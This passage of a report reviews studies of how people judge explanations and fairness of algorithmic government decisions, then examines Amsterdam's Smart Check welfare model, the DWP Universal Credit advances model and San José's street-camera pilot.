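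The researchers recruited 235 people in the United States: 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public, chosen to match the census by age, sex and race. Everyone read a card about one system and a report about the other, and wrote an email about each. The systems were a supermarket checkout that recognises faces and a camera that reads number plates in the supermarket's car park. Members of the public wrote to the business to ask it to remove the system or to thank it, and gave their reasons. The developers and compliance experts wrote to an ethics committee.

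| | Developers | Compliance experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email quality out of 5, with report | 2.17 | 2.31 | 1.91 |
| Email quality out of 5, with card | 3.53 | 3.59 | 2.92 |
| Average time, with report | 7 min 40 s | 9 min 55 s | 6 min 34 s |
| Average time, with card | 6 min 5 s | 7 min 24 s | 5 min 26 s |
| Usability out of 100, with report | 59 | 58 | 49 |
| Usability out of 100, with card | 67 | 69 | 63 |
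| Preferred the card | 58% | 58% | 70% |

The gain in quality is large, since members of the public wrote better emails with the card than compliance experts did with the report. Whether the card saves time is less certain, because the public's average time fell by only 68 seconds while individual times varied by several minutes.

Email quality is an indirect measure of understanding. To get full marks, an email had to make a clear recommendation about the particular system and support it with varied arguments about topics such as risks, data, benefits and mitigations. The card covers these in separate sections, so a reader could score well by taking a point from each. The researchers didn't test whether readers knew what a mitigation did or how much risk remained. Two of the paper's authors rated the emails. They weren't told which document each writer had used, but they were judging their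 own team's design, and phrases copied from the card might have shown them who had used it.

Both systems were hypothetical, and no participant was judging a decision about themselves. People can think more calmly about a supermarket camera than about losing a child. The researchers also drew up a card for a tool that helps allocate housing benefit, which is closer to a council's work, but they didn't test it with readers.

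Some participants thought the card had too little information. One developer worried that "there may be something missing in the big picture". Bogucka and colleagues agree that a card can't replace a detailed report, which supports the ICO's advice to explain in layers. They also cite an experiment by Bracamonte and colleagues in which people without expertise found a short description of an AI model easier to understand than a long one, but thought the AI slightly less trustworthy after reading the short one.

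According to other research they cite, people who struggle with numbers understand risks better as "3 out of 10" than as "30%". The council's letter to the Smiths used the first format for false alarms but gave the family's own scores as percentages.

### Fairness looks different to people who lose

Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, studied 579 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They told the workers that the site was trying out an algorithm to award its "Masters" qualification, which gives access to better-paid tasks. Each worker read how the organisation had built the algorithm and how often it made mistakes about different groups, then learned whether they had passed. The researchers had invented the algorithm and chosen the results at random.

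Half the workers saw almost equal error rates for every group, while the others saw large gaps, such as 10.7% for women and 2.6% for men. Describing the algorithm as biased lowered its average fairness rating by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, and a decision to fail the worker lowered it by about 1.0. Even workers who had expected to fail gave lower ratings when they did.

A council therefore can't learn much about its model by asking families whether they feel fairly treated. Most answers would depend on what the council decided. The answers also wouldn't reveal mistakes that suited the family, such as a low score that kept social workers away from a child in danger.

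Wang and colleagues also varied what they told workers about the process: who had designed the algorithm, whether it learned from data or followed experts' rules, whether the organisation published details about it, and whether staff considered each result before deciding. None of these facts had a clear average effect on ratings, and together they explained less than 1% of the variation.

This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to reassure people by describing a good process. But each description was only about a sentence long, and workers disagreed about what the facts implied. One thought human oversight would make the process fairer, while another was glad that no Amazon employee could make an error. Also, none of the four facts described a mitigation for a specific harm. The Smiths might care much more about a rule on unconfirmed referrals than about who wrote the software.

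Process did matter when the algorithm was biased. The researchers estimated how bias affected ratings of an algorithm that followed experts' rules, made the final decision alone and came with no published details. Bias lowered the rating by about 1.1 points if an outside company had built the algorithm, but by only 0.1 if the organisation's own computer scientists had. They suggest that people gave an in-house team the benefit of the doubt. If so, families may be less forgiving of bias in a model that a council bought than in one it built itself.

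Publishing details also made people mark biased systems down more heavily. This is a good sign for the people affected, because a biased system deserves a lower rating, though an organisation that wants high ratings might see it as a reason to publish less.

### Explanations, human oversight and appeals

An explanation may improve one part of fairness without improving another. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) measured two parts. Informational fairness is whether people think they received adequate information, and procedural fairness is whether they think the process was right. The 267 participants read about a fictional lender that used an algorithm to decide on loans for a holiday or a home. The descriptions differed in whether the lender explained its decisions, whether a person checked them and whether applicants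 could appeal.

Explanations raised informational fairness and the right to appeal raised procedural fairness, both of which contributed to people's overall sense of fairness. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight improved either kind, or that it mattered whether the loan was for a holiday or a home. Some further analysis suggests that oversight may make a process look less consistent and more open to bias.

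Oversight had no effect, which fits the Mechanical Turk experiment, where telling workers that staff considered each result made no clear difference. Organisations often mention human involvement near the top of their explanations, as the council's shorter letter did with its "trained professional". On this evidence, doing so may not even reassure people.

The result on appeals is less settled. Yurrita and colleagues report that Vaccaro and colleagues tested several appeal designs and found that none made people think the decision was fairer. In Yurrita and colleagues' own loan experiment, participants could still give low ratings for having a say and for being able to influence the result, even when the lender offered an appeal. These participants also only read about the appeal. Going through a real one, which might succeed or might take months and fail, could change their minds.

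More detailed explanations also have mixed effects. According to Yurrita and colleagues, Schoeffer and colleagues found that people rated informational fairness higher when an explanation contained more information, but that the explanations also made them question how the process worked. A council that measured only satisfaction with its letters would notice the higher ratings and might treat the questions as a problem. Yet a family needs to ask those questions if the process is at fault. If the Smiths read that the model counts every referral, for example, they should ask why it does.

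### Telling people about risks

General information about AI can change people's views more than dealing with an algorithm does. In a 2023 field experiment, researchers hired American workers on Mechanical Turk and told them that either an algorithm or a member of staff had assigned them to a better-paid or a worse-paid task. The workers rated comments that were mostly favourable to AI, mostly critical of it, or about fashion. Some days later, about 1,500 of them answered a survey that seemed to come from a different employer.

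Having an algorithm as a boss made no detectable difference to workers' support for AI in government, even among those it had given the worse job. Favourable comments made workers 12 percentage points more likely to support using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, and critical comments made them 8 points less likely. Support for using AI in parole decisions hardly changed. Workers who were sceptical at first also became more supportive after reading favourable comments.

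People are open to information, even when it contradicts their earlier opinions. This is encouraging if the information is balanced. But seven of the eight comments about AI that each worker read leaned one way, and the workers' opinions shifted in that direction. A council that lists its mitigations but omits the residual harm could probably shift opinion similarly.

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested how people respond when they are told about the risks of AI as well as its benefits. They showed about 1,200 people in the UK short descriptions of how the state handles taxes, welfare and bail. Some versions described officials doing the work, and others described AI doing it and the benefits that followed. A third set described the same benefits but added a risk: that the government would come to depend on the AI, that people might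 be unable to challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

Describing only the benefits of AI raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 but also made people feel less in control. On a seven-point scale of lost control, the average was 4.14 for officials, about 4.5 for AI when only its benefits were described, and around 5.4 when the description included any of the three risks. Mentioning any of these risks also lowered trust below its level for officials. About two-thirds of the people who read about a risk wanted the state to use less AI.

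The experiment is weak evidence that a council should keep quiet about residual harm, because Wuttke and colleagues described the risks without any safeguards against them, and an impact explanation is supposed to include both. The fall in trust may also have been reasonable, since people who learn that they might not be able to challenge a decision have less control than they thought.

*Algorithmic Inequality, Contestability, and Policy Support* (Pignataro, 2026) describes a planned Italian trial surveying 12,000 adults about a public voucher scheme with automated scoring. A third would read nothing of substance about inequality, a third would read that such systems can treat groups unequally, and a third would read about the same risk along with safeguards: an explanation, a right to a review and an independent audit. Each person would then randomly receive or be refused a voucher and say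 whether they thought the procedure was fair.

Pignataro predicts that safeguards will win back some of the support lost by mentioning the risk, but that they could also widen inequality, because an appeal takes some people more time and effort than others. The trial was registered in January 2026, before fieldwork began, and the registry entry contains no results. The safeguards in the survey are general promises, so even good results would not show whether the council had kept a particular promise, which is what the Smiths would want to know.

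### What people say they want

In February 2019, while the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute were preparing their guidance, two citizens' juries met for five days each, in Manchester and Coventry. Each had 18 members, who were each paid £500. The jurors questioned expert witnesses, then considered whether AI should explain its decisions even if that made it less accurate. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports how they voted on four uses of AI. For each use, they chose between a fully explained system that was less accurate than a human expert, a partly explained one that was equally accurate, and one that was more accurate but gave almost no explanation.

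| Use | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation | Almost no explanation, most accurate | Thought an explanation very or fairly important for the individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 | 10 |
| Kidney transplants | 1 | 2 | 33 | 13 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 | 24 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 | 26 |

In healthcare, jurors strongly preferred accuracy to an explanation. One group compared getting a kidney to winning the lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". In recruitment and criminal justice, most were willing to give up some accuracy for an explanation. Jurors wanted explanations in those two fields so that they could challenge decisions, learn from them and check that they had been treated fairly, according to the ICO blog post *When it comes to explaining AI decisions, context matters* (Hubbard, 2019). They expected an explanation from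 AI only where they would also expect one from a person.

Removing a child is probably closer to the criminal justice case than to the kidney case. The state acts against the family's wishes, the facts are often disputed, and parents would certainly expect a social worker to give reasons.

Thirty-six jurors can't represent the country, although they had far more time to think than survey respondents. The jury's organisers also chose the accuracy levels to make the choices clear, so the votes don't show how much accuracy people would give up in practice. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* surveyed people by asking them to set a slider between the two, and the results broadly supported its title.

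This trade-off matters less for an impact record than for an explanation of a model's reasoning. A hospital that wants to explain each result might have to choose a simpler, less accurate model, but a council can tell parents about its monthly checks without changing its model. The jury was asked about explaining decisions, so the research behind the guidance offers little direct evidence that people want to hear about foreseen harms or mitigations.

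In a British trial, *Public Attitudes Towards AI in Children's Social Care*, Gibbons (2025) planned to ask 2,211 adults to imagine that they work for a council and to choose between pairs of computer programs. In the baseline scenario, social workers judge 80 of every 100 referrals correctly, miss 10 children at risk and wrongly investigate 10 who are safe. Each program reduces one or both kinds of mistake by a stated number. The programs also differ in how much the council tells the public, how much information is available about each child's prediction, and whether the program recommends a decision or makes an initial one that stands unless the social worker overrides it.

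Gibbons can use the choices to estimate how many extra mistakes people would accept in return for a safeguard. For example, someone might choose a program that provides clear public information and spares four safe children an investigation over a secret program that spares eight. The registry entry, last updated in July 2025, gives the design but no results. Participants answer as council workers, and a parent facing an investigation might value the safeguards differently.

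People who receive care seem to notice different things from the general public. The innovation charity Nesta held 36 workshops with 281 members of the public and users of social care to discuss two AI tools, including Magic Notes, which is meant to reduce social workers' paperwork. Participants asked for spot checks, reviews by managers, and a role for people receiving care in judging the tools. Service users and the general public gave similar answers in polls, but Nesta found that discussion groups that included current service users were more likely to raise concerns about accuracy. A council that relied on a poll would have missed this difference.

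Nesta turned each discussion into a public label that summarised people's confidence and the safeguards they recommended. The developers of both tools accepted every recommendation. Members of the public had more influence here than in most of the assessments described so far, although accepting a recommendation does not guarantee that it will be carried out.

The largest survey, conducted across OECD member countries in 2025, asked people what they expect from governments. The OECD chapter *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports that 43% were confident that government AI would provide services better suited to their needs. Fewer were confident that governments would be transparent about using it (34%), that it would treat people fairly (35%) or that humans would keep the final say in critical areas (37%). Across six such questions, 35% of people were confident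 about none, compared with over 40% in the UK.

Scepticism was more common among people who thought they might face discrimination, and among people with less formal education. The best predictor of confidence was believing that the government would regulate new technologies appropriately. The OECD's figures can't show that better regulation would make people more confident, since people who trust the government may rate it highly on everything. But they do suggest that many readers of a council's letter will doubt its promises from the start, and may need evidence that somebody outside the council has checked them.

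### Getting a wrong decision changed

None of these experiments measured whether an explanation helped anyone overturn a wrong decision. In the Mechanical Turk experiment, the researchers assigned the results at random, so there was no right decision to find. In the loan experiment, people rated an appeal that they never made. A pre-test by Wuttke and colleagues came a little closer by measuring whether people believed they could effectively challenge an unfair decision by the state. Those who had read that AI decisions might be hard to challenge were less likely to believe they could, but people's beliefs about their chances could be too pessimistic or too optimistic.

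The Italian trial measures behaviour by letting people give up tickets in a real prize lottery to get an explanation or to appeal a refusal. But the survey decides at random which appeals succeed, with odds that Pignataro sets in advance, so a strong case is as likely to succeed as a weak one. The trial may show who appeals and how many tickets they will give up to do so, but it can't show whether an explanation helps people find a mistake.

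Interviews suggest that explanations alone often aren't enough for people to challenge a decision. *Contestability on the Margins* reports interviews with marginalised people in the United States and India about applying for public services and appealing against refusals. People needed to know why they had been refused, but many still couldn't act on the reason, because they were afraid to challenge the authorities or had no access to legal knowledge. The Smiths could face both problems, since they have reason to fear the council and may not know what evidence would persuade a reviewer that two old referrals were false.

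*Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports that people affected by algorithmic decisions want help making sense of a decision, support while they contest it, and a clear account of who is responsible. A letter based on an impact record can provide that account and some of the help with making sense of the decision, but the support has to come from a person, such as an advocate or a lawyer.

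A direct test would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could collect past cases, including some that experts agree were decided wrongly, and ask volunteers to play the family. Some volunteers would receive only the ordinary reasons, and others would also receive the relevant entries from the impact record, with the mitigations and the residual harm. The researchers would count how many wrong decisions each group challenged successfully and how many sound decisions it challenged without good reason. The second count matters because a letter that made everyone appeal would catch more mistakes but also swamp the reviewers.

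A council could learn more from real families, but it would be hard to justify withholding useful information from some of them for an experiment. It could instead introduce the longer letter in one district at a time, in random order, and compare how often reviewers changed decisions before and after the letter was introduced.

### Trust that the system hasn't earned

Many of these researchers treat increasing trust or perceived fairness as a goal. That makes sense if people distrust a good system and miss out on its benefits. But if the system is bad, a more trusting family is worse off because it is less likely to ask for a review, which would be the most harmful form of the "transparency fallacy".

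When Nesta's participants weighed up Magic Notes, a key factor was that 93% of social workers in pilot studies valued the tool and wanted to keep it. Reassuring evidence like this is easy to produce even when nobody has properly checked a system. Social workers could value a tool that saves them hours of typing even if it leaves out something a client said. The participants also asked for spot checks, which would be a better basis for trust if the council published the results.

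Trust is useful to the people affected only if it rises and falls with the quality of the system. The best sign of this in the experiments is Wang and colleagues' finding that people punished bias more when the organisation published details. Researchers could look for the same pattern with mitigations. Suppose two councils tell parents by letter that social workers must write their own assessment before they see the score. Checks show that staff followed the rule in 95 of 100 cases in the first council and 50 of 100 in the second. If neither letter gives the figure, parents have no reason to trust one council more than the other. An experiment could add the figures to half of each council's letters and test whether trust in the second council falls and whether more of its families ask for a review.

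## Cases in which the record was tested by events

Most of those experiments used systems invented by researchers. Three public bodies assessed real systems and later had to deal with the results. Amsterdam checked welfare applications, Britain's benefits department looked for fraud in requests for benefit advances, and San José, California, tested cameras on its streets.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

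The Dutch government used an algorithm to build risk profiles of families who claimed childcare benefits. Over six years, officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam began designing its own system, Smart Check, in 2019 and was determined to avoid a repeat. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw investigated the project together, using several versions of the model and data from its use on real applicants. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) gives the full account.

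Caseworkers in Amsterdam read every welfare application and can send doubtful ones to investigators, who may ask for bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted an algorithm called Smart Check to choose which applications to investigate in the caseworkers' place, flagging fewer people and catching a larger share of the applications with real errors. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people in debt collection.

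The main harm the city foresaw was that the model would learn prejudices from its training data, the results of 3,400 past investigations. The team excluded gender, nationality and age, and stand-ins for them such as postcodes, leaving 15 facts about each applicant, including assets and earlier benefits. The city defined fairness as spreading wrongful investigations evenly across groups. According to the Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the national algorithm register, the city also completed a data protection impact assessment and a human rights assessment, and trained staff not to trust the model too much. One employee would check each flagged case, a second would investigate it and a third would decide it.

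The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes people on benefits, did not. After the city presented the plan in autumn 2021, the committee persuaded it to use fewer variables and drop age. But in March 2022 the committee asked the city to abandon the project, because it affected people's fundamental rights and only about 3% of applications are fraudulent. The city continued with the project.

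In May 2022 the team tested the first version and found that it was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Leaving out nationality and gender had not prevented either bias. The team also tested the caseworkers and found that they were biased in the opposite direction.

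To correct the model, the team changed the weights of past cases in its training data, giving less weight to applicants with a non-Western nationality who had made real errors and more to those with a Western nationality. In tests, the new version was equally likely to wrongly flag Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and it seemed 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that equal averages could hide unfairness to smaller groups, such as migrant women.

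From April to July 2023, the city ran the model on nearly 1,600 real applications, which caseworkers also reviewed. The model flagged more people than the city had intended, and its selections were no better than the caseworkers'. It was also biased again, this time in the opposite direction.

| | More likely to be wrongly flagged: nationality | More likely to be wrongly flagged: sex |
|---|---|---|
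| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, May 2022 | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Corrected model, in tests | Neither | Not reported |
| Corrected model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women |

One possible reason is that the training data covered only people already selected for investigation, whereas the pilot covered ordinary applicants. Chance may also explain part of the change, since dividing 1,600 applications by result, nationality and sex leaves few in each group. The journalists also found a bias against applicants with children, which the city had missed because it had not looked for it.

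The team wanted about another year to improve the model, but in late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the politician in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later told the city council that continuing would have been very difficult to justify and that other parties would have been right to criticise him. The elected council was therefore the kind of forum that Metcalf and colleagues consider essential, although its members had heard about the project only in the month the pilot was due to start. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

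Stopping was reasonable, since the model had delivered neither of its expected benefits. But the city went back to caseworkers whom its own test had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

The public record is now misleading. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but leaves out the pilot's results. It still describes the model as fairer than the existing process on almost every sensitive characteristic, and better than staff at choosing which applications to investigate. An applicant who read the entry would learn what risks the city feared and what it did about them, but might conclude that the city had abandoned a fair and accurate system.

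### The British model for benefit advances

People who claim Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, can ask for a repayable advance before their first payment. In 2020, auditors reported about 100,000 suspected fraudulent requests over 18 months, worth £98 million to £147 million (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) responded with several controls, including a model trained on past claims, which it began using in 2021–22. The model scores each request for risk, and staff decide whether to pay the high-risk ones.

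DWP assessed the model's effects on equality before introducing it. In December 2024, a minister refused to publish that assessment, arguing that publication would make the model less effective against fraud (Parallel Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2024)). Outsiders therefore can't tell which harms the department foresaw.

More is known about its mitigations. Staff receive a mixture of high-risk and randomly chosen requests, without seeing the risk score or knowing that the model sent them. People who are refused can apply again, and the refusal does not automatically end their claim for the benefit itself. The department also analyses the results for unfairness. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reported that the department was doing this weekly by July 2024 because of some evidence of bias towards selecting older claimants.

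The department's annual report mentioned a fairness analysis but gave only the conclusion that the results did not present "any immediate concerns" (Public Law Project's *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*). The department had completed the 11-page analysis in February 2024 and found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the analysis through a freedom of information request, and the press reported its contents in December 2024.

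Parliament's Public Accounts Committee then criticised the department for doing too little to understand the effects of machine learning. DWP agreed to publish its analysis of bias (Public Law Project, *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*). It first published detailed results in July 2025, in its fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025). The figures below cover the year to March 2025. A figure of 2 means twice as likely as the comparison group. A referral counts as correct if staff refused the advance.

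| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

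For people aged 66 and over, the likelihood of referral was 49 times as high, but they made up only 0.1% of the data.

The department treats a disparity as a good result if both figures are above 1 or both are below it. This is a weak test because a result can pass even if the model needlessly refers that group more often. Suppose the model refers 100 of every 10,000 requests from single claimants, and staff refuse 40 of those and approve 60. On the published ratios, it would refer 83 of every 10,000 requests from couples, and staff would refuse about 8 and approve 75. The model would refer couples less often but needlessly refer them more often, yet the department rated its result for couples as good. The department doesn't publish the actual share of refusals, but the same problem arises if staff refuse more than about 21% of the single claimants whom the model refers.

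The result for non-UK nationals doesn't depend on that missing number. The British model refers them 2.27 times as often, and the referrals are no more likely to be correct, so they face at least 2.27 times the rate of needless referrals. The model is therefore unfair by Amsterdam's definition.

DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination and that it could reasonably keep using the model. It also accepted that the model was not working as well as expected for some age groups, and promised to retrain it and measure the disparities again. The harm from a needless referral is usually smaller than in Amsterdam, since the median delay is one day. But some people wait longer, and even a day matters to someone with no money for food. Older claimants and non-UK nationals are also more likely to have to find extra evidence, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins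 to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*.

The analysis could test only one legally protected characteristic, age, because too few of the people the model flagged had answered the department's optional equality questions. According to Trendall, Amnesty International told the Public Accounts Committee that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

In December 2025 DWP published a transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*. By Trendall's count, the department withheld details in 17 fields, on the grounds that they could help fraudsters. The field for risks and mitigations repeats the conclusion that concerns were minimal, although other fields list the safeguards. That month, the department's most senior official told MPs that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then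 refused (Schofield (2025), in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*).

Claimants can learn from the department's general privacy notice that it may use AI, and they can appeal against a decision in the usual way. But a woman whose advance is late has little chance of finding out why, because the official who handles her request doesn't know that the model referred it. Hiding the referral from officials is a sensible way to stop them from trusting the model too much, but they then can't explain the model's role to her. Someone else in the department would have to look it up.

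Two official responses in 2026 did little to fill the gap. In August, the IMA, the watchdog for EU citizens' rights, closed an inquiry after seeing classified information indicating that the model does not use nationality, or anything similar, as a risk factor. IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) concludes that the EU and associated citizens it protects are at no increased risk of disadvantage. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the published figure of 2.27, unless these citizens fare much better than other non-UK nationals. Amsterdam's first model also left out nationality and was still biased by it. In October, an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, and for the results by protected characteristic. The minister replied that the department does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation",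 and gave none of the figures (UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026)).

Trendall expected a separate assessment of the model's effectiveness to give details of the retraining. The department's letter to MPs about that assessment, *Universal Credit advances model effectiveness assessment* (DWP, 2026), became public in September, and readers can check it for evidence that the promised changes followed. By November the department was testing another model to select existing Universal Credit claims for review, according to *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, 2026). This time the department could publish its fairness results before anyone has to request them.

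### San José's street cameras

In July 2023, San José's city council asked staff to find out whether object-detection software could help enforce a 72-hour parking limit. Governing reported that a city car with half a dozen cameras drove through the south of the city, and four companies ran their software on the footage. The software looked for potholes, blocked cycle lanes, dumped rubbish and vehicles in which people were living. One company reported finding ten such vehicles on two streets, according to Tomorrow's World Today. Possible signs that someone was living in a vehicle included covered windows and rubbish outside.

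The system's purpose was unclear from the start. The council had asked about parking enforcement, while officials hoped the system would help connect homeless people with services. Advocates feared that the city would use it to clear encampments and impound people's homes.

The city's digital privacy office had expected such worries. Before the wider public knew about the pilot, it began working with a Data & Society lab on an assessment that community organisations could comment on. *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Young and Kneese, 2025) reports that many of the residents who took part worked for immigrant rights, and that the city contacted homelessness organisations directly. Participants wanted to know whether the city would use the detections to punish people or to help them find housing. They also talked about high rents and long waiting lists for shelters,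 which no change to the software could fix.

In 2024, while the assessment was still under way, *The Guardian* put the pilot on its front page. After a fierce public reaction, the city stopped looking for lived-in vehicles and encampments and turned to road safety, which residents had named as a priority during the assessment. The assessment probably influenced what the city did next, but the newspaper coverage forced it to decide. Young and Kneese reach much the same view, and their account is more believable because it is unflattering to their own lab's method. The city might still have made the change later without the article, since it had planned to use the residents' comments before adopting the technology more widely.

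It isn't clear who paid for the work in San José. Young and Kneese raise the question of who pays for impact assessments in general, but don't answer it for this case. Data & Society's *The Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* describes the lab's staff as research partners rather than consultants, which suggests that the city did not simply hire the lab. But the paper leaves budgets and payments to participants for a later report, so it doesn't show who covered the staff's time or whether residents received anything for theirs. This matters to a council considering a similar project, because nearly all of the lab's projects have taken far longer than expected.

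City staff told the researchers that they could have addressed some of the concerns in the article by holding the assessment in public or posting it earlier. The city has continued to work on detecting street problems. Data-Smart City Solutions asks how the city can make sure its choice of what to detect reflects communities' needs, since residents' repair requests miss the problems that nobody reports.

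### What the second look found, and who saw it

Amsterdam is the clearest case of a later assessment finding what an earlier one had missed. Tests on old data suggested that the corrected model was fair and more accurate than staff, but in four months of real applications it was neither. This fits researcher Hilde Weerts's view, in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, that people can only really establish discrimination once it has happened, though a small pilot limits how many people it affects. The bias against parents also shows that a team can repeat an assessment and still miss a harm if it never measures the affected group.

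Later analyses by Britain's DWP also found disparities in live use. Outsiders cannot tell whether its first assessment missed or predicted them, because that assessment is secret. DWP also acted much more slowly than Amsterdam, which stopped within months of its pilot. DWP announced retraining 17 months after its February 2024 analysis and kept the model running. San José's case does not really test re-assessment, because the city changed its plans before the first assessment was complete.

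In all three cases, information reached the people affected late, incompletely or through somebody else. Amsterdam was the most open, and its welfare clients' committee saw the plan early enough to change it. British claimants had to rely on a charity's request and pressure from MPs for information. The department went to court to try to keep details of the model's data risks secret, according to *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, a report by the campaign group Big Brother Watch. Most people in San José learned about the cameras from a newspaper. None of these accounts describes anyone receiving the impact explanation that the 2020 guidance recommends giving with a decision.

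Three cases are too few to show how often any of this happens, and these are unlikely to be typical. Amsterdam handed over its files immediately because it was confident it had built a fair system, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, whereas other agencies had resisted similar requests for months or years. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Rotterdam and the French benefits agency admitted they had never tested their models for bias, so they had no comparable record. Reporters also have little reason to write about a council that fixed a problem after its second review, or one that filled in a form and never looked at it again.

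The cases are better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens. Amsterdam's pilot shows that a model can pass a bias test on old data and still be unfair in use. It can't prove that the city's paperwork caused the decision to stop, because a politician with the same pilot results and no impact assessment might also have stopped. To learn how often records make a difference, researchers would need to choose systems at random from a public register, before knowing how they turned out, and follow them for several years.
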